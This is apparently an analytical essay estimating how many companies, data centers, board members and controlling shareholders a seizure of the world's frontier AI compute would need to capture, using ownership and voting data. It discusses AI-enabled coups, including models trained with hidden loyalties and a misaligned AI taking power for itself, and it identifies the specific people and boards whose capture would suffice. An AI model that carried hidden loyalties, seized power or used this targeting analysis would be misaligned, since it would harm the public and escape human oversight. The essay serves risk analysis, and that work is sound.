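# How many facilities and firms a seizure of frontier AI compute would need to capture

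## What is frontier compute, and how would one count what a seizure must capture?

Frontier compute is the processing capacity that companies use to train and run the most capable AI models. It consists of specialized chips, which their owners install by the tens or hundreds of thousands in large data centers. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts this year's spending on it by America's biggest technology companies at about $670 billion, or about 2 percent of US GDP. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, five American companies hold over 70 percent of the world's capacity.

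Concentration on that scale matters for political power as well as for markets. Suppose a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company tried to take permanent control of frontier compute. The more firms, boards of directors or data centers that person had to capture, the more accomplices they would need and the more people could refuse. The number of captures required varies a good deal with what one counts and with what the person wants the compute for.

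### Chips, models and data centers

An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Google and Amazon design their own. Developers need these chips both to train models and to run them. In training, software adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model, called its weights, until the model performs well on a vast body of data. Running the model, or inference, means using the finished weights to answer questions, write code or do other work. A frontier training run uses many thousands of chips at once. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a single copy of the finished model might need only a few dozen. But popular models run in so many copies that most AI compute goes to running them.

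Epoch AI treats a group of buildings as one data center when they stand near each other (usually less than 10 kilometers apart), share a hardware owner or an operator, and contain AI hardware. The buildings on such a campus, or site, may or may not form one network. The company that owns the chips often rents them out over the internet, which is called cloud computing. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent nearly all the compute they use. Epoch AI credits rented chips to the owner, not the tenant. A count could credit them to either, but it must use the same rule throughout to avoid counting the same chips twice.

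Since chips differ in speed, researchers convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the peak number of 8-bit operations each can do per second, then divides by the H100's peak, about 1.98 × 10^15. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100e. This unit measures only peak arithmetic speed. Memory and the speed of the links between chips also matter greatly for training, so a million H100e scattered over fifty small sites is less useful than a million on one networked campus, even though the two count equally.

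### Why a ruler might want the capacity

A coup needs soldiers to follow the plotters' orders and officials to keep the state working, and any of them can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that sufficiently advanced AI would weaken this check in three ways. A leader could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to the leader alone. Someone inside an AI developer could train hidden loyalties into systems that armies and ministries later adopt. And a small group with sole access to the best models could gain an unmatched advantage in strategy, weapons design, persuasion and hacking.

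Hidden loyalties don't require a seizure of compute, because a model with a planted loyalty can act on it while running on chips that other people own. The other two dangers depend on who has the chips. The size of an AI workforce depends on how many copies can run at once, and sole access lasts only as long as nobody else has the capacity to build an equally capable model. So a ruler who means to stay in power permanently has reason both to hold a large stock of chips and to keep everyone else's small. Courts, regional governments, opposition parties or foreign states with comparable models could use them to find out what the ruler is doing and to organize against it.

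The argument assumes AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials and that obeys. A commenter in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong doubts that it would obey. Someone attempting such a coup has to trust the AI to carry it out and cannot easily use humans to keep it in check, so the attempt would make it easy for a misaligned system, one with aims of its own, to take power for itself. That risk gives a prudent plotter a reason to hesitate, but it makes the attempt no safer for everyone else. Chips are also useless to the ruler without model weights, electricity and engineers who keep coming to work. A count of captured chips therefore gives a minimum for the task and leaves out much of its difficulty.

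### Why chips are easier to control than data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues wrote for regulators, but the properties that make compute a good handle for a regulator make it a good one for a usurper too. They rate the ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on four properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
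| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are judgments, but they have concrete reasons behind them. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before storage and cooling, and it needs a large building, permits and a power connection, so it is hard to overlook. Compute is also excludable, meaning that one party can keep others from using it. Whoever possesses a chip controls its network connection and power supply and can cut anyone off, and a chip running one party's computation cannot run another's at the same time. Anyone can use an algorithm once it is published. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Chips are also easy to count,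 and their specifications are public, whereas nobody has a good way to measure a research team.

The remaining property is that supply is concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. This would matter after a seizure, when whoever had taken the existing chips could hope that rivals would be slow to replace them, provided the supply chain stopped supplying those rivals.

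The last column of the table shows a limit on what a seizure can do. It can restrict the training of new frontier models and the running of models on a mass scale, but it does not remove copies of a trained model's weights held elsewhere, which people can run on a modest number of chips.

Frontier compute is also a tiny part of all computing. Sastry and colleagues estimated that AI chips for data centers made up less than 1 percent of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A seizure could leave almost every phone and laptop in the world alone. They acknowledge weaknesses in their case. Each year, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, and if developers learn to split one training run efficiently over many smaller data centers, the relevant compute will be harder to find. They also warn that a state could use the same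 controls to entrench an authoritarian regime.

### Three routes to a seizure

A seizure means taking control of compute without the owner's free consent. It can happen in three ways, each with its own natural unit for counting.

Someone can seize compute by occupying sites with soldiers, police or other armed people. The unit to count is then the site. The occupiers can switch the chips off almost at once, but using them is harder because it requires operators and models.

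Someone can instead seize compute by taking control of firms. Whoever controls a company's decisions, through its executives, its board or threats against either, can direct all its sites without entering any of them. The unit to count is then the firm or the board. Controlling a tenant gives less power than controlling an owner, because the owner can stop serving the tenant.

A government can also issue a legal order, by statute, emergency decree or court judgment. One order may bind every firm in the jurisdiction, so the count can in principle fall to one. But companies can contest an order and employees can ignore it. If they resist, the government soon needs police to enforce the order at each site, and the number of sites matters again.

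New technology could change what a seizure must capture. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that would stop working, or slow down, unless a regulator periodically renewed a digital license. They regard the idea as risky, and one risk is that whoever controlled the licensing could disable every such chip, which would reduce the count to one. Another of their speculative proposals is multiparty control, under which a large training run would start only after several parties had signed for it. A ruler would then need every signature to start a run, but would need to control only one signatory to block other people's runs.

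### Holding compute and denying it

A seizure may aim to use compute or to stop others from using it, and this distinction applies with or without special chips. The first aim requires holding a target share T of the world's capacity, say half or three quarters. The second, denial, requires leaving nobody else able to complete a frontier training run.

Denial depends on how much compute is left outside the seizure. Let r be the run threshold, the smallest capacity that can complete a frontier run in a stated time, written as a share of world capacity. If everyone outside the seizure can pool their chips, their combined share must be smaller than r, so the seizure must take more than 1 − r. With an invented threshold of 5 percent, that is more than 95 percent of the world's AI compute, far more than a bare majority. If outsiders cannot pool their chips, the seizure only needs to take each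 holder whose own share is at least r, and there may be few of those. How well distant sites can work together on one run therefore matters a great deal for denial and much less for holding.

### The capture count

For the aim of holding, the calculation is short. List the holders, whether firms, boards or sites, by their share of total capacity, largest first, so that s1 ≥ s2 ≥ s3 and so on. The capture count for a target T is

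k(T) = the smallest k for which s1 + s2 + … + sk ≥ T.

Taking the largest holders first reaches T with the fewest holders, as an exchange argument shows. If a group of k holders leaves out one of the k largest, replacing its smallest member with that holder never lowers the group's total. Repeating this swap turns any group of k into the k largest, so no group of k holds more than they do. If the k largest fall short of T, so does every other group of k.

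Taking the largest holders first minimizes only the number of captures. If the largest holder would fight in court and two mid-sized ones would comply when asked, the easiest seizure may involve more holders than the minimum. Finding the easiest set is a version of the knapsack problem, which ranking by size doesn't solve. It would also require a measure of how strongly each firm would resist, which nobody has.

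An invented example shows how far the counts can diverge. Four firms own twenty sites with 100 units of capacity between them:

- Firm A has 40 units, in eight sites of 5.
- Firm B has 30, in one site of 18 and three of 4.
- Firm C has 20, in one site of 12 and four of 2.
- Firm D has 10, in one site of 6 and two of 2.

Suppose also that a frontier run needs 10 units.

| Aim | Firms to capture | Sites to capture |
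|---|---|---|
| Hold half of all capacity | 2 | 6 |
| Hold three quarters | 3 | 11 |
| Hold nine tenths | 3 | 15 |
| Deny a run, if it must fit on one site | 2 | 2 |
| Deny a run, if each firm can link its own sites | 4 | 11 |
| Deny a run, if all outsiders can pool | 4 | 16 |

Capturing half of the capacity takes either two firms, A and B, or the six largest sites. Those sites are spread across all four firms, so a ruler who seized them would be in conflict with every company in the market, whereas seizing A and B would leave C and D alone. Going from half to nine tenths takes one more firm but nine more sites, because the remaining capacity is at small sites.

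In the denial rows, if a run has to fit on one site, only B and C own a large enough site, so a ruler could leave A, the largest firm, untouched. Once firms can link their own sites, A and D also become threats, with D having exactly enough capacity. Ranking by total size gives the right answer for holding, but for denial one has to rank by the capacity each holder can use for a single run.

### Two existing measures

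Blockchain researchers use nearly the same count. A blockchain is a ledger that many separate computers keep jointly. In systems such as Bitcoin, computers called miners compete to add entries, and a party with most of the processing power can override the others. Srinivasan and Lee's *Quantifying Decentralization* defined the Nakamoto coefficient as the smallest number of entities that together reach 51 percent of a subsystem's capacity, and allowed a modified version for other thresholds. The capture count for holding is this modified coefficient, applied to chips. Srinivasan and Lee wanted a count because the usual inequality index, the Gini coefficient, runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't show how many entities an attacker would need. In their illustration, a thousand exchanges have a Gini of 0.8 and ten miners have 0.7. The exchanges look more centralized, but compromising the system might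 take 57 exchanges or only three miners.

The 51 percent threshold from blockchains does not apply to AI compute. A majority in a blockchain has a technical power that a minority lacks, but owning 51 percent of the world's AI chips gives no control over the other 49 percent. Any target share for compute therefore has to be justified by what it would let its holder do.

The coefficient assumes that the entities it counts are independent, and this weakness does carry over to compute. *Sybil Defense* (2023), a blog post about blockchain security, dismisses the coefficient as useless for Bitcoin and Ethereum, arguing that the entities coordinate out of sight. That goes too far, since one can merge the entities that act together and count again, but counting them separately can overstate how many captures are needed. In March 2022 attackers used a single vulnerability to take control of five of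 the Ronin blockchain's validators, the computers that approve its transactions, and stole over $625 million. Compute owners could likewise share a controlling shareholder or obey the same government. Srinivasan and Lee themselves showed that the result depends heavily on the unit counted. If one counted countries instead of miners, Bitcoin's coefficient when they wrote was 1, because a Chinese crackdown alone would have hit most of the mining.

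Competition authorities prefer the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares. It suits their purpose because it rises whenever two firms merge, but markets with nearly the same index can differ greatly in how many firms a seizure would need to capture. The index is 0.25 in a market of four firms with 25 percent each, and 0.255 in a market with one firm at 50 percent and fifty firms at 1 percent each. To hold three quarters of the capacity, a ruler would have to capture three firms in the first market and twenty-six in the second.

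The capture count also fails to reflect some changes in concentration. If firms C and D in the example above merged, the Herfindahl index would rise from 0.30 to 0.34, but the number of firms needed to hold half, three quarters or nine tenths would not change.

### Counting with incomplete data

Nobody has a full list of the world's AI data centers. If the identified sites hold a fraction q of world capacity, capturing all of them yields only q, and the list cannot show how many sites a larger share would require. Epoch AI estimated on December 3, 2026 that the sites in its database held 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. The September figure was 44 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On the central estimate, the best public list therefore cannot show how many sites a seizure would need to capture to hold half the world's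 capacity.

If the target is smaller than q, the share of world compute that the list tracks, the list can be used to count what a seizure must capture. The target first has to be converted, because a share T of world compute is a share T/q of tracked compute. Holding 40 percent of world compute takes 87 percent of tracked compute if q is 46 percent, the central estimate, and 51 percent if q is 79 percent. If q is only 30 percent, capturing everything on the list would not meet the target. Skipping the conversion makes a seizure look easier than it is, since half of tracked compute is only 23 percent of the world's on the central estimate.

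Gaps in the list can also push a count up. Suppose a researcher studying the twenty invented sites had missed the one with 18 units. Reaching half of all capacity from the known sites would then seem to take nine captures, when the true answer is six. A count from an incomplete list is therefore an upper bound, provided the shares are measured against the true total. How far it exceeds the true count depends on which sites are missing. Epoch AI considers larger data centers more likely to be found and expects many of the missing sites to be under 100 megawatts. If that is right, counts for modest targets are close to the true number, but the number of captures needed rises quickly for high targets, which require taking many small, unlisted sites.

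Ownership data cover more of the world but are coarser. Epoch AI puts a significant minority of chips under "Other", which covers dozens of smaller cloud companies, businesses with their own hardware, research laboratories and projects backed by non-US governments. Counting "Other" as one holder would make the total too low. Epoch's "China" category is also a group of companies and does not mean state ownership. A count of firms has to split that category up, although a single entry might be about right if Beijing seized the chips by legal order.

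## How many companies own most of the world's AI chips?

Google, Microsoft and Amazon together owned a little over half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Adding Meta brings the share to about two thirds, and adding Oracle, the smallest of the five hyperscalers (the largest US data center companies), brings it to 71 percent. Epoch AI estimates that the five companies owned 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024, so ownership became more concentrated while the stock of chips multiplied. The data here end in December 2025 because Epoch AI's estimates for the following quarter were not yet final.

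Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives the dataset's figures for the individual hyperscalers. Epoch AI's account of its methods adds two smaller owners, CoreWeave and xAI. CoreWeave is the largest of the "neoclouds", newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. xAI is an AI developer that SpaceX acquired and now calls SpaceXAI. The shares are fractions of a world total of roughly 20 million H100e.

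| Owner | H100e at end of 2025 | Share | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% | 42% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 13% | 55% |
| Meta | about 2.25 million | 11% | 66% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% | 71% |
| CoreWeave | about 0.85 million | 4% | 75% |
| xAI | about 0.55 million | 3% | 78% |

Other published figures for the five hyperscalers' share are lower. Epoch AI wrote in an earlier newsletter that they controlled about two thirds of the world's compute, up from about 60 percent at the start of 2024, and Network World reported "more than 60%". A correction probably explains the difference. According to the changelog of Epoch AI (2026), until April 15, 2026 the dataset counted Oracle's Nvidia chips a second time under "Other" owners, which added about a million H100e to the world total. The five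 firms' 14.2 million H100e are 68 percent of 21 million, the total with the double count, and 71 percent of 20 million, the total without it.

### How Epoch AI assigns chips to owners

Few companies disclose how many AI chips they buy, so Epoch AI estimates how many chips of each kind exist, mainly from the chip makers' revenue and average prices, and then divides each maker's chips among the buyers.

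The owners of Google's and Amazon's own chips are easy to identify. Through 2025 Google rented out its TPUs but did not sell them, and Epoch AI knows of no outside sales of Amazon's Trainium chips, so each company is counted as the owner of all the chips it designed. TPUs make up about three quarters of Google's capacity, so its lead over Microsoft depends little on guesses about which companies bought which chips.

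Nvidia's chips are harder to assign to owners, because Nvidia has many customers and often sells to them through server makers. It has told investors several times that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI relies on analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia for the split among them. Their estimates for 2024 work out to about 21 percent of that revenue for Microsoft, 11 percent for Meta, and 8 percent each for Amazon and Google.

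Epoch AI had no comparable analyst figures for 2025, so it checked the old shares against the companies' capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11 percent, Nvidia chips would have been a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in a year when AI was driving that spending up. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13 percent. It estimated Oracle's share at 7 to 8 percent, partly because Oracle spent about half as much as Meta and said the vast majority went on equipment rather than land and buildings.

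Hyperscalers' shares of revenue slightly understate their shares of chips, because the biggest buyers get a discount. Suppose hyperscalers make up a fraction h of the market and pay a fraction d less than the price p that everyone else pays. They pay p(1 − d), while the average price is p(1 − hd), so each dollar buys them (1 − hd)/(1 − d) times as many chips as it would at the average price. If h is one half and d is between 5 and 10 percent, they get 3 to 6 percent more chips, and Epoch AI raises its estimates of their chip counts accordingly.

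CoreWeave discloses its power capacity and, up to 2024, its number of chips. At typical rental prices, the chips that Epoch AI estimates CoreWeave has would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion the company actually earned. The ownership estimates are probably weakest for AMD, where one research firm's figures for 2024 assign about half of the units of its main chip to Meta and 30 percent to Microsoft. AMD chips are a small part of the world total, so even a large error there would not change each owner's share much.

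Epoch AI leaves out the chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves, which they make in far smaller numbers than Google and Amazon make theirs. It also counts the company that controls the chips as their owner, even where outside investors or landlords have a stake in the site.

### Three firms or four

Google and Microsoft together own well under half of the world's AI compute. The three largest owners have about 10.95 million H100e, just under a million more than the 10 million that would be half of the world total. The estimates could be off by that much, so the three may not own half.

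Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives 90 percent intervals of 4.25 to 5.85 million H100e for Google and 1.87 to 2.84 million for Meta. If Google is at the bottom of its interval and the chips subtracted from its estimate belong to firms outside the top three, the three largest owners would hold 51 percent. If Microsoft and Amazon had also bought about 3 percent fewer chips than Epoch AI estimates, the three would fall below half, and a ruler would need a fourth firm to reach it.

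Errors that move chips from one large owner to another matter much less, because the capture count uses the three largest owners, whoever they are. If a million of Microsoft's H100e belonged to Meta instead, Meta would enter the top three, which would still hold about 54 percent. Many errors also affect several owners at once. If Epoch AI has overestimated Nvidia's total sales, correcting the error would lower the fleet estimates for Microsoft, Meta and the smaller clouds, and the shares would change less than the fleets.

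The best estimate is therefore that three companies own most of the world's AI chips, and a cautious estimate is four. Four companies would own about 60 percent even if Google and Meta were both at the bottom of their intervals. Two companies would own most of the chips only if Google were at the top of its interval and Microsoft owned about 20 percent more than estimated, with the world total unchanged.

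### Higher targets, and China

Beyond half, each additional firm soon adds little. The six largest owners on the list hold three quarters of the total by a margin of less than a percentage point, so seven is the safer count. Those seven hold 78 percent and are the only large owners named. Tesla, which disclosed about 120,000 H100e of training capacity in September 2025, would add barely half a percentage point.

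CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next fifteen neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If so, those fifteen together have at most about 4 percent of the world's compute, and a ruler who captured all twenty-two companies would hold no more than about 82 percent. Nobody has published the data needed to count how many firms hold 90 percent, but the number must be large.

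Chinese companies together own just over 5 percent of the total, about as much as Oracle alone. According to Epoch AI, this share has fallen over time, and Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China. The figure leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025, which would raise the Chinese share to between 6.5 and 13 percent. It assumes that these chips came mostly through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies, so counting them as Chinese would reduce the share of "Other" but not the hyperscalers' shares. Even if all Chinese owners are treated as a single holder, it still takes three holders to reach half of the total.

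Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The US share covers a different set of chips from the five hyperscalers' 71 percent, because the hyperscalers also build data centers abroad and many of the chips in the United States belong to other owners.

### What 2026 may have changed

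Figures on who owns the world's AI chips go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and expects similar growth in 2026. If the stock reaches 60 million H100e by the end of 2026, two thirds of it will be less than a year old. Google, Microsoft and Amazon held 55 percent of the stock in December 2025 and would need about 48 percent of the chips added in 2026 to keep more than half of the total.

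The evidence on whether they have lost it is mixed. Nvidia reported that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter ending January 2026. But Broadcom, which helps design and supplies Google's TPUs, doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100e, which equals 40 percent of Google's capacity at the end of 2025.

Some of those TPUs may belong to Anthropic, which placed $21 billion in orders with Broadcom. Epoch AI expected about one gigawatt of these TPUs in 2026, or roughly 600,000 chips. At 2.3 H100e each, that would be about 1.4 million H100e, more than Oracle's whole fleet last December, and would make Anthropic one of the larger owners. But it isn't certain who will own them. Tom's Hardware describes the 2026 gigawatt as part of an agreement with Google Cloud, and Epoch AI calls the ownership of a related data center project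 complicated. About 3.5 more gigawatts are due from 2027, according to a Broadcom filing quoted in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*.

### Counting by user

A ruler might care more about who builds frontier models on the chips than about who owns them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute, owned or rented, five leading developers had in December 2025 for research, training and running their models.

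| Developer | Median, H100e | 90% interval, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have 54 percent of that. Two developers therefore have more than half of these developers' compute, and it takes four to reach three quarters, because the top three have 74 percent. The list omits Chinese developers and the in-house laboratories of Microsoft and Amazon, so a complete list might give higher counts.

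The intervals overlap so much that it is uncertain which two developers are the largest, but the finding that two developers have more than half is fairly robust. Moving each developer in turn to the top or bottom of its interval, with the others at their medians, leaves the two largest with more than half in nine of the ten cases. The exception is Meta at the top of its interval, where OpenAI and Meta would be the two largest and would together have slightly less than half.

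The estimate for OpenAI has the firmest basis of the large ones. The company disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and a separate calculation from its cloud spending gives nearly the same number of chips. The estimate for DeepMind is less certain, because Google doesn't say how much of its compute DeepMind gets. Google has said that about half of its machine learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind uses 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the internal half, which makes 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 46 percent of Google's running chips. The true share could plausibly be a third or two thirds.

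The order may also have changed since then. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending is growing more slowly, by a factor of three a year.

### Most AI compute is not frontier compute

The five developers' 6.1 million H100e equal 31 percent of the 20 million that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. But the 6.1 million estimate covers only chips in operation, while the sales total includes new chips, which can spend months in transit or waiting for installation. If the delay is one quarter, about 16 million H100e were running, and the five developers used 38 percent of them. If it is two quarters, about 12 million were running, and their share was 51 percent. Epoch AI judges that the five probably had less than half. If so, capturing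 all five developers would not give a ruler most of the world's working AI compute, but capturing three or four owners would.

The remaining chips have many other uses. Google rents a large part of its fleet to outside customers. Google and Meta use AI models to choose which advertisements and posts people see, and outside analysts estimated in mid-2025 that this took about half of Meta's chips. Smaller AI companies train their own models, and others run models whose weights anyone can download. Video generation, biology and robotics also use some.

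Frontier developers also use only part of their compute for training. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and development and serving its users. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to experiments and a minority to final training runs. If the other four developers resemble OpenAI, research and development occupies about a fifth of the world's running AI chips, and final training runs occupy less than a tenth.

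Someone who seizes chips to run a huge AI workforce can use nearly any large fleet, since chips that now rank advertisements could be switched to running language models. Stopping everyone else from training would require taking more than the chips now used for frontier training, because other owners could switch theirs to the task. The largest training run that Meta disclosed in 2025 used 32,000 H100 chips, less than 5 percent of what the company had owned at the end of 2024. Tesla's 120,000 H100e would have been enough for several runs of that size. Frontier runs have grown since then, but the comparison suggests that many owners too small for the table above could matter to an attempt to stop others from training.

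### Who rents from whom

Like OpenAI and Anthropic, the other three developers now rent compute from other companies. Epoch AI's notes identify these arrangements, most of which began or grew in 2025 and 2026:

| Developer | Main owners of its compute | Other suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | Google, Amazon |
| Google DeepMind | Google | SpaceX, through a lease to Google |
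| Anthropic | Amazon, Google | SpaceX, CoreWeave |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | Google, CoreWeave, Nebius, reportedly Oracle |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX | Oracle, at least in 2024 |

The same table shows that capturing one owner could affect several developers. Google supplies four of the five developers. CoreWeave, a much smaller company, supplies three and also rents chips to Microsoft, which passes capacity on to its own customers. A single customer, almost certainly Microsoft, accounted for 45 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Whoever controlled CoreWeave could therefore disrupt Microsoft's cloud business without seizing Microsoft itself.

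SpaceX now rents AI chips to its competitors. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, one of SpaceX's two large campuses near Memphis, and part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 has about 280,000 H100e. Google agreed to rent 110,000 of SpaceX's chips, probably about another 280,000 H100e, for $920 million a month from October. The startup Reflection AI has a smaller lease. By mid-2026 the two campuses together had about 1.4 million H100e. An order to SpaceX could take away SpaceXAI's main source of compute and also reduce the supply of Anthropic and Google.

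Google and SpaceX together thus supply at least some compute to all five developers, but capturing those two companies would not necessarily stop all five. Amazon's two main campuses for Anthropic, for example, held between 500,000 and 700,000 H100e at the end of 2025, roughly half of what Anthropic used. Losing them would have hurt Anthropic badly without shutting it down. The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* notes that Anthropic trains its models on Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips, so it has practice working with several suppliers. Taking away each developer's largest source of compute would probably require capturing five owners: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX.

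The rental map indicates that the three largest owners very likely hold most of the frontier developers' compute as well as most of the world's. In December 2025, Google and Amazon owned nearly all the compute that DeepMind and Anthropic used, about 2.8 million H100e, or 45 percent of the five developers' total. The three owners' share would pass half if Microsoft provided just over a sixth of OpenAI's compute, and it very likely provided more, as one of OpenAI's principal suppliers. If Microsoft provided all of it, the three owners' share would have been 74 percent.

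## Who inside and around a company can hand over its compute?

Controlling a firm requires controlling the people who give orders in it, and the number of these people varies by firm. Shareholders elect a board of directors, the board appoints a chief executive, and the chief executive directs the staff who run the data centers. Meta and SpaceX each have a founder with enough votes to choose the board. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, two founders together have enough votes, and at Microsoft and Amazon nobody has more than a modest block.

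### Who has the votes

Most of the founders' power comes from stock with unequal voting rights. Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten, and the two founders own most of Class B. According to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), Larry Page had 27.4 percent of the votes in April 2026 and Sergey Brin had 25.3 percent, which together make a majority. If they disagreed and every shareholder voted, Page would need just under half of the remaining votes to win, and Brin slightly over half.

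Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta without needing another shareholder's support. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) puts his share of the votes at 60.8 percent, although he holds only about 13.5 percent of the shares. This year the board recommended voting against a shareholder proposal on the two-class share structure. Zuckerberg could have defeated it alone even if every other shareholder had supported it.

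Elon Musk has even more control over SpaceX. He held 85.1 percent of the voting power before the company sold shares to the public in June, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) projected that he would hold 82.3 percent after the sale if the banks running it used their option to buy extra shares, and SpaceX (2026) later announced that they had.

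Oracle gives every share one vote. Its co-founder Larry Ellison held 1.16 billion shares in July 2025, according to Trendlyne's *Historical shareholding details of Mr. Lawrence J. Ellison*. That was about 40 percent of the shares then outstanding. Trendlyne lists 36 percent, apparently because it divides by a larger share count. Many shareholders never vote, and if turnout fell below 80 percent, Ellison's 40 percent would be a majority of the votes cast.

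Microsoft and Amazon also give each share one vote, but neither has a founder with a block of shares as large as Ellison's. Jeff Bezos has less than a tenth of Amazon's votes. The largest shareholders in both companies include fund managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard, which invest other people's savings.

| Company | Share of world AI compute, end of 2025 | Largest individual voters | Their share of votes |
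|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | 25% | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 52.7% together |
| Microsoft | 17% | Nobody with a large block | – |
| Amazon | 13% | Jeff Bezos | under 10% |
| Meta | 11% | Mark Zuckerberg | 60.8% |
| Oracle | 5% | Larry Ellison | about 40% |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 3% | Elon Musk | 82.3% |

Page, Brin, Zuckerberg and Musk have voting majorities in companies with about 39 percent of the world's AI compute. Adding Oracle, where Ellison holds a block of shares, brings the total to 44 percent. Even if all five founders cooperated and CoreWeave joined them, the total would reach only 48 percent. The quickest way past half is therefore through Microsoft or Amazon, where a ruler would have to win over the board or a chief executive who answers to it.

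The few fund managers that hold shares in all these companies probably do not offer a shortcut to the companies' compute. BlackRock has 2.5 percent of the votes at Alphabet and 2.8 percent at Meta, where founders hold a majority and can outvote it. The three largest fund managers together hold around a fifth of Microsoft and of Amazon. That could help decide a close board election, but it gives them no power to direct either company's staff. Vanguard has also split up its holdings. Its subsidiaries have reported their shares separately from the parent since January 2026, according to Alphabet.

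### What a board can order

A board can commit the company to nearly anything the company may lawfully do. It can lease a data center to a new customer, give a government agency priority on the chips, or dismiss a chief executive who refuses. Alphabet is a Delaware corporation, and under Delaware's default rules a majority of the directors makes a quorum and a majority of those present decides. Alphabet has ten directors, so six could hold a valid meeting and four of the six could carry a motion. If the boards of Microsoft and Amazon are of similar size and follow similar rules, twelve directors across the three companies could formally commit over half of the world's AI compute.

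That number is a legal minimum, and a plotter would be unwise to rely on it. Directors who missed the meeting would normally have had notice of it, and they could resign publicly or go to court. Executives and engineers would then have to carry out the board's order, and they can refuse. A chief executive can act faster than a board, because many decisions about which customer gets which chips never reach the directors. Three chief executives might therefore be enough to hand over three firms' compute for a few days, but each would have to keep the board unaware or compliant, because it can appoint a replacement.

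A controlling shareholder has no authority as a shareholder to give employees orders, but can replace the directors, and the threat of doing so usually makes a vote unnecessary. Page and Brin are directors of Alphabet, but Sundar Pichai runs the company and John Hennessy chairs the board, so the founders would have to persuade or replace them. Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman and chief executive as well as its controlling shareholder. If Meta's board dismissed him, he could use his votes to elect a new one.

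SpaceX's board cannot dismiss its chief executive. Musk is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, and under the charter only the holders of Class B shares, most of which are his, can remove him from the board or from his posts as chairman and chief executive. Class B holders also elect 51 percent of the directors, rounded up, on their own. The count for SpaceX is therefore one person, at least for formal authority.

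A ruler who took Musk's shares would not get the same power. With some exceptions, such as transfers to family members, a Class B share becomes a Class A share when its owner transfers it, and its votes fall from ten to one. SpaceX warns investors that if Musk gave up enough Class B stock, other Class B holders could gain the right to choose most of the board. The ruler would do better if Musk kept his shares and cooperated, willingly or out of fear. Founder control of this kind makes a company easier to capture through one person but harder to capture by buying or confiscating stock.

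### Duties and lawsuits

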